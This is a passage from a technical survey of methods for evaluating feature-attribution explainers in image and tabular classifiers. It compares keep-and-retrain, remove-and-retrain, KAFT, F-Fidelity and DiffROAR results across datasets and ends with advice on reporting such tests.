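One response is to keep more of the original network. Cai and colleagues propose two versions of the keep test that need less computation and start from the explained model instead of random weights. Keep and fine-tune (KAFT) continues to train the whole network on the altered images. KAFT-C freezes the earlier layers and trains only the classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores. The corresponding removal test, |RAFT-C|, produced the results for magnitude ranking given earlier.

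| Version | Weights that change | Training images | Epochs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | all, from random values | 100% | 30, 80 and 300 |
| KAFT | all, from the explained model | 20% | 30 on each |
| KAFT-C | final layer only | 10% | 10 on each |

Cai and colleagues say that KAFT-C is 100 times faster than full retraining when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the epochs (passes through the training images). The settings in the table reduce the number of images processed in training by a factor of 30 on MNIST, 80 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on STL10. Training only the final layer also reduces the computation in each step. None of these factors includes the computation needed to produce the explanations.

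The next table gives the accuracy of the two new versions, in percent, with 10% of the pixels kept.

| Dataset and version | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, KAFT | 55.95 | 87.55 | 94.77 | 98.95 |
| MNIST, KAFT-C | 32.87 | 59.15 | 74.22 | 96.47 |
| CIFAR-10, KAFT | 42.17 | 46.35 | 62.52 | 69.99 |
| CIFAR-10, KAFT-C | 19.12 | 19.81 | 23.89 | 31.57 |
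| STL10, KAFT | 33.86 | 36.26 | 37.01 | 42.57 |
| STL10, KAFT-C | 15.30 | 19.23 | 19.59 | 36.26 |

In every row, Integrated Gradients comes first, SmoothGrad second and the gradient third, the same order that full retraining gave. The agreement on first place is fairly convincing, but the agreement on second and third is less so. On STL10, SmoothGrad leads the gradient by less than a point in both versions, which is within the variation between runs. Comparing three explainers is also a small test of whether one procedure can replace another. The removal test |RAFT-C| also puts Integrated Gradients first on all three datasets but reverses the order of the other two explainers, again with some differences too small to trust.

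### What freezing gains and loses

Freezing the lower layers partly answers the objection. In the four-feature example, X2 is a copy of X1. Suppose a network's hidden layers pass on X1 and discard X2, and an explainer wrongly gives X2 the highest score. Full retraining on X2 alone gives 90% accuracy, but KAFT-C gives 50% because nothing about X2 reaches the final layer, so the explainer correctly gets a low score.

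The protection is incomplete. If the hidden layers pass on both features and the original final layer gives X2 a weight of zero, a new final layer can learn to use X2 and reach 90% again. KAFT protects even less, because every weight can change and the network can learn to use X2 at any level. Both versions also train on images masked by the explainer, so class information in the masks can still affect the result.

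With freezing, accuracy falls even for the random baseline, which keeps the same share of randomly chosen pixels in every version, so the information available hardly changes. On MNIST, its accuracy falls from 78.62% with full retraining to 55.95% with KAFT and 32.87% with KAFT-C. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 63.34% to 42.17% and then 19.12%, and on STL10 from 60.19% to 33.86% and then 15.30%. The network adapts less completely to the altered images, so some of the distribution shift that retraining was meant to remove returns. Smaller training sets and shorter training may account for part of the drop, since both change along with the freezing.

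A low score in KAFT-C can therefore mean that the kept pixels are uninformative or that the frozen layers cannot process such unusual images. On MNIST, switching from full retraining to KAFT-C lowers accuracy by 2.5 points for Integrated Gradients and by almost 46 for random selection. Cai and colleagues would expect this if Integrated Gradients keeps the pixels that the hidden layers rely on. But its images still look like thin digits, which may also disturb those layers less than the scattered dots left by random selection, and the two effects cannot be separated using accuracy alone.

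### Fine-tuning once on random masks

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the explained model without using any explanations, then use the same fine-tuned copy for every explainer.

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on training inputs from which random features are missing, up to a fraction $\beta$ of each input. The default is 10%.
2. Score the features of each test input and take the $s$ highest.
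3. Delete a random part of those $s$ features and record the drop in the copy's accuracy. Do the same with the remaining features.
4. Repeat the random deletions 50 times and average.

If an input has $n$ features and $\alpha$ is the share to delete from each group (50% by default), the numbers deleted are

$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)\ \text{from the top} \qquad\qquad \min\big(\alpha(n-s),\ \beta n\big)\ \text{from the rest}$$

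With 1,000 features and the top 100 selected, each trial deletes either 50 of the top 100 or 100 of the other 900. If the explainer is good, the first deletion should cause a large drop and the second a small one.

The cap keeps every altered input within the range the copy was trained on. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, fell from 73.23% accuracy to 41.81% when 10% of the pixels were missing. The fine-tuned copy scored 73.10% on intact images and 72.97% with the pixels missing. Because the training masks are random, the copy also cannot learn to associate the shape of a mask with the class. EVAL-X uses random masks for the same reason, but it hides about half of the features during training and tests on far smaller selections.

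The cap also keeps at least 90% of the input present, so the second measurement shows only that losing a few low-ranked features does little harm. It doesn't show that the top features are sufficient by themselves, which keep-and-retrain is meant to test. Duplicates can hide an important feature in the first measurement too, but only if the copy of the model can use them.

### Checks against a known order

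To test the procedure, Zheng and colleagues made explanations whose relative quality they knew. They mixed increasing amounts of random noise, usually 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, into an explanation from an established explainer. A sound test should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. They compared F-Fidelity against both deletion on the original model and retraining, selecting between 5 and 95% of the features.

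The table gives rank correlations with the correct order, where 1 is perfect and −1 is exactly reversed. The signs of the removal results are adjusted to fit this scale. In the keep columns, deletion starts from the bottom of the ranking. PAM contains sensor readings of human activity, and Boiler contains readings for detecting mechanical faults.

| Data, network and starting explainer | Removal, original model | Removal, retraining | Removal, F-Fidelity | Keep, retraining | Keep, F-Fidelity |
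|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PAM, CNN, Integrated Gradients | −0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.71 | 1.00 |
| Boiler, LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

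F-Fidelity gives the best or equal-best result in every comparison in the table. Its advantage over retraining is large for removal on images. On CIFAR-100, for example, retraining almost exactly reversed the order of the Grad-CAM versions. Zheng and colleagues attribute such failures to leakage through the masks and possible problems with convergence, but did not test the two causes separately.

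The results in the keep column favour retraining more than expected. On photographs, the ranking was perfect in all four cases, including the two where the removal test went wrong. This supports Cai and colleagues' preference for the keep test without relying on theory to decide which explainer should win. The evidence from sensor data is weaker. The correlation on PAM was −0.71, but this figure is unstable, since the average correlation at individual fractions was +0.68.

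Adding noise is a fairly easy check to pass, however. The versions differ greatly in quality, and noise also scatters the selected pixels, so a test could rank the versions correctly by responding to the shape of the mask. The check also doesn't show whether the noise-free explanation was faithful to begin with. F-Fidelity was less successful with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, where its correlation for removal on CIFAR-100 was only 0.26.

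Fine-tuning may also contribute less than the limited random deletions. R-Fidelity, an earlier measure, uses partial random deletion on the original model. It matched F-Fidelity's perfect scores on Tiny-ImageNet and on CIFAR-100 with SmoothGrad-Squared, but did worse with Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, scoring −0.20 for removal. On two text datasets, even ordinary deletion on the original model recovered the order almost perfectly, so Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler measures when a model tolerates missing features.

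The F-Fidelity paper also proves that the method can estimate how many features belong to the most influential group. As $s$ grows, the drop from deleting top features increases until $s$ reaches the size of that group, and eventually falls as less important features make up more of the selection. But the proof assumes that the explainer ranks the features correctly, so the estimate cannot reveal that an explainer has missed some features in the group.

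### Is the copy still the same model?

F-Fidelity also evaluates an altered copy of the explained model, although the copy is closer to the original than a fully retrained model would be. Zheng and colleagues found that larger values of $\beta$ make the copy more tolerant of missing pixels but reduce its agreement with the original's predictions. Even with $\beta$ at 10%, a vision transformer's accuracy on intact CIFAR-100 images fell from 50.25% in the original to 46.91% in the copy, and a convolutional network's accuracy on Boiler rose from 82.22% to 86.39%. Grad-CAM heatmaps of the original and the copy looked alike on Tiny-ImageNet, but Zheng and colleagues compared them by eye.

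In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) question the reason for changing the model at all. If deleting a word changes a trained model's output, they argue, the deletion is clearly the cause. A model trained on such deletions might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

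They still object to unfamiliar inputs, for another reason. Suppose a model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, then tested by replacing each word with a mask symbol that never occurred in training. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for that symbol. The model learned nothing about the symbol from its training data, so the output largely reflects the random starting weights and other training settings. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, so a score based on that output would mislead them.

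They prepare the explained model itself. During training, they add a copy of each text that keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its words or word fragments. The same weights are then used for the model's real predictions and for the test. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average across six text datasets. This method removes the objection about a second model and lets the tester evaluate individual explanations, which retraining does not. But only someone who can decide how the model is trained can use it. For a model already in use, the tester has to accept either unfamiliar inputs or a modified copy.

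### The cost of each option

The compute required depends on how many models the tester trains and how many inputs the explainer has to score. The table compares the options for three explainers on ImageNet, with five deletion fractions and five repetitions where a method retrains for each explainer. The table covers one of the two tests and leaves out the random baseline.

| Option | Training runs | Inputs scored per explainer |
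|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 75 from scratch | 1,331,000 |
| KAFT | 75, on 20% of the training images | 306,000 |
| KAFT-C | 75, final layer only, on 10% of the training images | 178,000 |
| F-Fidelity | 1 fine-tuning run | 50,000 |
| Training the explained model on random deletions | none beyond its own training | 50,000 |
| ROAD | none | 50,000 |

Computing the explanations can take a large share of the total computation. Hooker and colleagues used 25 steps for Integrated Gradients and 15 noisy copies for each wrapper, so SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients requires 375 gradient computations per image, or about 500 million for all of ImageNet. KAFT-C reduces the number of images to score only about sevenfold, because the whole test set still needs scores. Testers can reuse the scores for every fraction and for both tests, so adding the second test doubles the training but requires no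 new explanations.

Zheng and colleagues timed the evaluation of two explainers on Tiny-ImageNet, which took 7,378 seconds with remove-and-retrain and 4,026 with F-Fidelity. Most of F-Fidelity's time went on its single fine-tuning run, so each further explainer would add about 550 seconds, compared with about 3,700 for remove-and-retrain. At those rates, ten explainers would take about 2.3 hours with F-Fidelity and a little over ten with remove-and-retrain. The real difference could be much larger, because the timing allows for only one retrained model per explainer, while a full removal curve needs a new model at every fraction. The timing also casts some doubt on the favourable keep results above, since Zheng and colleagues may not have retrained separately for each fraction and order of deletion.

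## Reading the two tests together

Researchers have proposed combining the results of the keep and removal tests into a single number, either the difference between the two accuracies or the area between two accuracy curves. Either number makes it easy to rank explainers, but very different pairs of results can produce the same value.

### Top features minus bottom features

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, train one new network on images that keep only the top fraction $k$ of the pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom fraction $k$. They call the difference in test accuracy DiffROAR. The images that keep only the bottom pixels are the same ones a removal test produces, so the score combines the two tests. If $K(k)$ is the keep accuracy with the top fraction $k$ kept, and $R(t)$ is the removal accuracy with the top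 fraction $t$ deleted, then

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = K(k) - R(1-k)$$

At 10%, the difference is the keep accuracy with the highest-scored 10% of pixels kept minus the removal accuracy with the highest-scored 90% deleted. A positive value means the highest-scored pixels are more useful to a new network than the same number of lowest-scored ones. A random ranking gives zero on average. Every ranking gives zero at $k = 100\%$, where both networks are trained on whole images.

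Hooker and colleagues did not report this difference, but their accuracies for ImageNet are enough to calculate it.

| Ranking | Top 10% kept | Top 90% deleted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 63.60 | 63.53 | 0.07 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.79 | 65.94 | −0.15 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 | 2.18 |
| Guided Backprop | 71.03 | 70.38 | 0.65 |
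| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradient | 63.25 | 11.09 | 52.16 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on Integrated Gradients | 67.55 | 29.41 | 38.14 |
| VarGrad on gradient | 53.38 | 10.41 | 42.97 |
| VarGrad on Integrated Gradients | 67.17 | 25.25 | 41.92 |

Subtracting has the advantage of canceling anything that raises both accuracies equally. On Food 101, for example, plain SmoothGrad on the gradient has a high keep accuracy but a difference of only 0.16 points. But random selection gives a difference of −0.24 points, so the difference cannot separate SmoothGrad from a random ranking. The retrained networks nevertheless reached about 83% accuracy with SmoothGrad and 68% with random selection.

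A large difference can also hide a failure. SmoothGrad-Squared on the gradient has the largest value in the table, yet its top tenth of the pixels was no more useful than a random tenth. Comparing each accuracy with its own random baseline, $K_0$ or $R_0$, makes this visible:

$$K - R = (K - K_0) + (R_0 - R) + (K_0 - R_0)$$

For SmoothGrad-Squared on the gradient, the three parts are −0.35, 52.44 and 0.07 points, so the whole difference comes from the removal test. For SmoothGrad-Squared on Integrated Gradients, they are 3.95, 34.12 and 0.07. The second explainer beat random selection in both tests, but its total is 14 points lower than the first's.

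### Checking the sign of the difference

Cai and colleagues suggest a simpler use of the two tests, which is to compare their accuracies when the ranking is signed. They argue that an effective explainer should have a higher keep accuracy than removal accuracy, because features with positive scores should support the decision more directly than features with negative scores. If removal accuracy is higher, the explainer may have assigned the signs wrongly. They present this comparison as a way to learn something from the removal test despite its trouble with negative scores.

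The table shows the results of the check on their three small datasets after full retraining with 90% of the features deleted. Each entry is the keep accuracy minus the removal accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.45 | 8.04 | 1.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.47 | −0.71 | 4.32 |
| STL10 | −1.74 | −3.14 | 11.33 |

Integrated Gradients passes on all three datasets, while the gradient and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST. SmoothGrad's failure on CIFAR-10 is uncertain, because the two accuracies differ by about as much as their standard deviations (0.59 and 0.72). The other three failures are clearer and are consistent with the gradient's sign depending on lighting.

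The size of the difference between keep accuracy and removal accuracy is a poor guide to an explainer's quality here. On MNIST, Integrated Gradients has the smallest difference but the highest keep accuracy, 98.99%. Its removal accuracy is nearly as high because strokes with negative scores remain after removal. The check can therefore flag a suspicious explainer, but it should not be used to choose between two that pass.

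### Standard and adversarially trained networks

Shah and colleagues used DiffROAR to test the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They ranked pixels by gradient magnitude and retrained five times at each fraction. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The perturbation budget is the largest alteration allowed.

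For ordinary networks, the results varied by dataset:

- On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the difference was positive at every fraction below 100% for a small fully connected network.
- On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, a similar network's gradients did no better than a random ranking at most fractions.
- On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with 80,000 images in ten broad classes, the difference was negative for ResNets when less than about 40% of the pixels remained. The pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

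Adversarially trained networks had positive differences on all four datasets, and the difference grew with the budget. On SVHN, with 5% of the pixels left, one such network had a keep accuracy about 40 points above its removal accuracy. Adversarial training also raised the difference for other architectures. With 20% of the pixels left, the differences for ordinary training were about −5 points for DenseNet121, 2 for InceptionV3 and 1 for VGG11. Adversarial training with a budget of 6 out of 255 brightness levels raised all three to about 15 points.

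The negative results bear on the dispute over negative scores because Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by gradient magnitude and retrained fully. Pixels with large negative gradients therefore cannot have stayed in the images by falling to the bottom of a signed ranking, and something else must have made the lowest-ranked pixels so useful. Ranking by magnitude is also not always an improvement. When they multiplied each gradient by the sign of the pixel's value and ranked by the signed result, an ordinary ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 did better than with magnitudes at fractions below 50%.

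They also replaced the deleted pixels with random noise instead of zeros on CIFAR-10 and got the same results. They argue that the fill cannot matter because every class gets the same one. But the mask can differ between classes even when the fill does not, and random noise is easy to see in a photograph, so this experiment does not rule out mask leakage.

The improvement with adversarial training may occur because the gradient describes such networks more faithfully, or because the networks rely on more informative pixels, which any faithful explainer would then select. Accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot distinguish between these explanations.

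### BlockMNIST

To separate them, Shah and colleagues made a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determined the label. Each BlockMNIST image consists of two 28-by-28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other contains the same square pattern of lines in every image, so it carries no information about the label. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

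Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the whole uninformative block to zero changed almost none of their predictions, so both relied on the digit. But the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The informative pixels are the same for both, so this difference lies in the gradients.

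Shah and colleagues call this error feature leakage. The gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images, as well as where it appears in this one. (Mask leakage is a separate problem that concerns the pattern of deletions.) They tested the idea with BlockMNIST-Top, where the digit is always in the upper block. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on these images highlighted only the digit. These networks scored 100% on images of the same kind but about 55% when the digit moved to the bottom, so they had learned to detect it only in the upper block. Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and two other attribution methods also marked the uninformative block in the original BlockMNIST.

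The gradient measures how the output would respond to a change, and drawing a digit in the empty block might well change the output. Shah and colleagues accept that the gradient's behaviour is natural in this sense, but point out that a user looking for the pixels behind a prediction would misread the heatmap.

The results of both tests can be calculated in their theoretical model. Each example has ten features. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label (+1 or −1), and the other nine are zero. They prove that a simplified version of a wide network with one hidden layer has a solution whose gradient is equally large on each of the first five features and zero on the rest. Networks with 10,000 hidden units had gradients like this and classified every example correctly.

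Suppose a tester breaks the ties among those five features at random. If the tester keeps only one feature, it is the informative one a fifth of the time, so the best keep accuracy is $0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 50\% = 60\%$. Removing the top nine leaves a feature that is always zero, so removal accuracy is 50%. The table compares this gradient with an explainer that always ranks the informative feature first.

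| Features left | Keep accuracy, gradient | Keep accuracy, correct ranking | Removal accuracy, either | DiffROAR, gradient | DiffROAR, correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 60 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 of 10 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 5 of 10 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With five features left, the gradient gets a perfect result even though four of the five features it marks are uninformative in that example. Only a stricter limit exposes the error, because the two tests penalise an explainer for marking irrelevant features only when those features push relevant ones out of the selection. This is a reason to include small fractions.

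DiffROAR also cannot be used to compare rankings on some data, whatever fraction is chosen. Shah and colleagues describe data in which each example's features are either all positive or all negative, and this sign determines the label. Any remaining feature then reveals the label, so every ranking gets a difference of zero.

### The area between two curves

Results at a single deletion fraction can be unrepresentative, so Cai and colleagues plot the keep and removal accuracies against the fraction deleted and measure the area between the two curves, which they call ΔAcc. In 2015, Samek and colleagues had proposed a similar area for tests without retraining, comparing deletion of the most relevant regions first with deletion of the least relevant first. They noted that the area depends on the heatmap, the classifier and how well the deletion method removes information without adding false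 structure.

If both curves used the same ranking, the area would be the average of DiffROAR over all fractions:

$$\Delta\text{Acc} = \int_0^1 \big(K(1-t) - R(t)\big)\,dt$$

Cai and colleagues measured at nine fractions, from 10 to 90%. The curves meet at both ends, so the area between them is a tenth of the sum of the nine differences. For the gradient on a ResNet50, the differences range from −1.44 to 5.44 points and add up to 28.44, which gives an area of 2.84.

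However, they rank features by signed score for the keep curve and by magnitude for the removal curve. Suppose three pixels have scores of +3, −3 and 0. Keeping the top third by signed score leaves only the +3 pixel, and deleting the top two thirds by magnitude leaves only the 0 pixel. Neither image contains the −3 pixel, so we can't tell from comparing them whether that pixel was informative. The area compares strong positive evidence with weak evidence, whereas the sign check compares positive with negative evidence.

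The curves also come from the faster versions of the tests, which retrain only the final layer. On the small datasets, the areas were as follows.

| Dataset | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| STL10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |

Integrated Gradients now leads by a wide margin on MNIST, where it had the smallest difference in the sign check. Ranking by magnitude in the removal test deletes the strokes with negative scores that had kept its removal accuracy high. So the choice of ranking, together with the restricted training, can move the same explainer from last place to first.

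### Results on ImageNet

Cai and colleagues then applied the faster tests to two networks already trained on ImageNet, the convolutional network ResNet50 (76.13% accuracy on intact images) and the transformer SwinT (81.47%). They added three explainers. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs instead of using one. Smoothed Integrated Gradients adds noise to the points along the path from the reference to the image.

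The table gives the published areas and splits each into two rounded parts, calculated from the accuracies at the nine fractions. The keep part is how far, on average, the keep curve lies above the random baseline, and the removal part is how far the removal curve lies below it. Positive values are good in both.

| Explainer | ResNet50, area | Keep part | Removal part | SwinT, area | Keep part | Removal part |
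|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −4.4 | 7.2 | −5.02 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | −4.2 | 13.8 | 14.43 | −0.4 | 14.8 |
| Gradient × Input | 13.04 | 3.2 | 9.8 | 2.14 | 2.6 | −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 9.4 | 12.1 | 3.31 | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 8.2 | 12.6 | 15.59 | 13.6 | 2.0 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 30.05 | 20.3 | 9.7 |

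On SwinT, SmoothGrad and Expected Gradients have almost the same area, but SmoothGrad gets all of its area from the removal test, while Expected Gradients gets nearly all of its area from the keep test. With half of the pixels deleted, keep accuracy was 42.01% for SmoothGrad and 65.30% for Expected Gradients, compared with 45.39% for random selection. Removal accuracy was 24.14% for SmoothGrad and 42.88% for Expected Gradients. Despite the similar areas, someone who needs a small set of pixels that still identifies the object should prefer Expected Gradients.

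Even the two parts leave out some detail. SmoothGrad's keep part on SwinT is close to zero because the gaps between its curve and the random one nearly cancel. The curve was 12 points below random with 10% of the pixels deleted and 19 points above with 90% deleted.

Smoothed Integrated Gradients was the best explainer on both networks. SwinT still reached 68.54% accuracy with the half of the pixels it ranked lowest deleted. The explainers that use a reference input also did well on ResNet50, though the fill value in these tests favours them, as noted earlier.

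Cai and colleagues had expected Integrated Gradients to do well everywhere and describe its result on SwinT as a performance collapse, with curves "nearly indistinguishable from the random baseline". That fits the removal test, where it was up to 3.3 points worse than random and never more than 1.4 points better. In the keep test, however, it beat random at every fraction, by up to 6.6 points when half of the pixels were deleted. The standard deviations were about 0.1, so this advantage is real, but it is far smaller than the smoothed version's 23 points. Cai and colleagues' example images also show high scores in uninformative regions.

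One of the two proposed causes is saturation. If the network's output is almost flat along most of the path from the reference to the image, the average gradient mainly reflects the flat stretch, and adding more points along the path does not help. The evidence offered for this is that Integrated Gradients did about as well on SwinT as Gradient × Input, which uses a single point.

The other proposed cause is cancellation between interacting features. Cai and colleagues give the example $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, explained at (1, 1) with the reference (0, 0). Changing either feature alone from 1 to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1. But the two features are equal everywhere on the straight path, so their gradients are zero there and Integrated Gradients gives both a score of zero. They suggest that averaging over paths that leave the straight line solves this problem, and that the added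 noise in the smoothed version has this effect.

The remedy does not work in their example. If $x_1$ changes from 0 to 1 before $x_2$ does, the scores are +1 and −1. In the other order they are −1 and +1, so the average is still zero for both. Adding random noise around the straight path also gives an average of zero, because the gradient $2(x_1 - x_2)$ is positive as often as negative. Noise could still help in less symmetrical functions, or by moving some points off a flat stretch, which would support the first explanation. Noise might also help by smoothing out noisy gradients. SmoothGrad beats the plain gradient by over 19 points of area on SwinT without using a path. Cai and colleagues did not test the proposed causes separately.

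### Four possible outcomes

Comparing each test with its random baseline gives four possible outcomes. The table shows an example of each, with the random baseline in brackets. The first three examples come from the 2019 experiments, which retrained the whole model, with a tenth of the image left. The last comes from the tests that retrain only the final layer, with half of the image left.

| Outcome | Case | Keep accuracy | Removal accuracy | Other possible explanations |
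|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both | VarGrad on gradient, Birdsnap | 55.03 (37.24) | 9.23 (38.12) | The explainer finds the bird without reflecting the model |
| Passes keep only | Integrated Gradients, Birdsnap | 62.64 (37.24) | 60.30 (38.12) | Redundant pixels, negative scores or mask leakage |
| Passes removal only | VarGrad on gradient, ImageNet | 53.38 (63.60) | 10.41 (63.53) | Compact masks, interacting features or a faulty figure |
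| Passes neither | Gradient, SwinT | 43.26 (45.39) | 49.23 (45.39) | Frozen layers that react to the shape of the mask |

**Passing both** tests is the result hardest to attribute to distortions in the tests themselves. Mask leakage tends to raise both accuracies, and deleting compact areas probably lowers both, so neither would easily produce a high keep accuracy together with a low removal accuracy. On Birdsnap, VarGrad also beat the edge filter by 10 points in the keep test and 35 in the removal test. It most likely ranks informative pixels high and uninformative ones low. But this ranking doesn't necessarily describe the network, because a separate program that located the bird in each photograph might do equally well.

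**Passing only the keep test** could mean that the explainer found enough evidence to identify the bird but missed other evidence. The signed ranking partly explains this result for Integrated Gradients. The pattern of kept pixels may also have helped, because Integrated Gradients' keep accuracy is higher than the 59.92% that networks reached with a random nine tenths of the pixels.

An explainer might **pass only the removal test** if it marks one large area containing the object, because a small part of that area, such as a patch of fur, may be harder to recognise than scattered pixels. Features that work only in combination could have the same effect. VarGrad's keep accuracy of 53.38% may be an error, as noted earlier, but VarGrad on Guided Backprop had the same outcome. It reached 62.09% in the keep test on ImageNet, 1.5 points below random, and 14.93% in the removal test.

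**Passing neither** suggests that the scores are of little use, or even rank features backwards. The gaps for the gradient on SwinT are 2.1 and 3.8 points, many times the standard deviations. Smoothed Integrated Gradients passed both halves on this network, so the test can be passed there. Negative scores cannot explain the gradient's removal result, because that half ranked pixels by magnitude. The negative DiffROAR values for ordinary ResNets are further evidence against the plain gradient, and they come from full retraining.

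Applying the same classification to all twelve explainers of 2019, with a tenth of the image left, gives these counts.

| Dataset | Passes both | Keep only | Removal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Food 101 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

On every dataset, the six explainers with signed scores pass only the keep test. The six with magnitudes always pass the removal test, and some also pass the keep test. Some keep results are close to the random baseline, and one explainer on Food 101 missed it by only 0.03 points. Even so, which tests an explainer passes depends heavily on whether its scores are signed, and much less on its base explainer.

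### Running and reporting the pair

Some recent papers reduce the removal test to one number. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the area under the removal curve on CIFAR-10. Its new explainer has the smallest area, with accuracy falling to about 30% when half the pixels are removed. The paper concludes that this explainer identifies the features essential to the model's decisions most accurately. An explainer that passes only the removal test would also have a small area, so the keep test would be a useful addition.

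*AGOP-IxG* (2026) computes a similar area on two tables, one about incomes and one about credit-card defaults. It averages the scores over all rows to get one ranking of the columns, which rules out mask leakage. The area covers deletions of up to 50%, and stopping there could miss most of the effect on photographs. On Food 101, SmoothGrad-Squared on the gradient was 11 points better than random with 50% of the pixels deleted and 60 points better with 90% deleted.

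A tester should therefore report both curves in full, including fractions where very little of the input remains. The keep accuracy with 10% kept should appear next to the removal accuracy with 90% deleted, each with its random baseline. The tester should also report a second baseline that ignores the model, such as an edge filter for images. Readers need the number of runs and the standard deviation across them to judge small gaps. A difference or an area can accompany the curves but should not replace them.

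Explainers with signed scores need two sets of curves, one ranked by signed score and one by magnitude. Each set should use the same ranking in the keep and removal tests. If accuracy after removal falls only under the magnitude ranking, pixels with negative scores probably kept it high under the signed ranking. If it stays high under both, redundancy or mask leakage becomes a more likely explanation.

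To measure leakage, a tester can train a network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, and report its accuracy next to the keep accuracy. Repeating the tests with another fill value shows whether the explainers' ranking depends on the fill. At least one fill should be hard to tell from real pixels.

The report should also state the explainer's settings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that scores are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, such as the reference input and what it means for a feature to be absent, and it proposes a ten-item checklist for stating them. For these two tests, the most important details are the reference, the fill value, the class being explained and whether the explainer scores the logit or the final probability.

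With five fractions, two tests, two rankings and five runs, one explainer requires training 100 networks. The random baseline adds 25, because it serves both tests, and the edge filter adds 50. A second fill doubles the total to 350, and networks trained on the masks alone bring it to 400. Each further explainer adds 250. On a large dataset, a tester could avoid most of this training by using the second fill and the mask-only networks at only one or two fractions, or by running the full set on a smaller dataset first.

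Data with known relevant features can reveal errors that accuracy on photographs would miss. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) uses such data to check whether explainers give lower scores to features that matter less, and its method needs only a fixed number of trained models. The paper concedes that success on its images doesn't guarantee correct scores on real ones, but argues that an explainer that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. Testers can also use data with known relevant features to check keep-and-retrain and remove-and-retrain themselves, by moving a relevant feature to the bottom of an otherwise correct ranking and seeing whether either accuracy changes. The data should include exact copies of features and features that matter only in combination, because the two tests are most likely to miss an omission in those cases.
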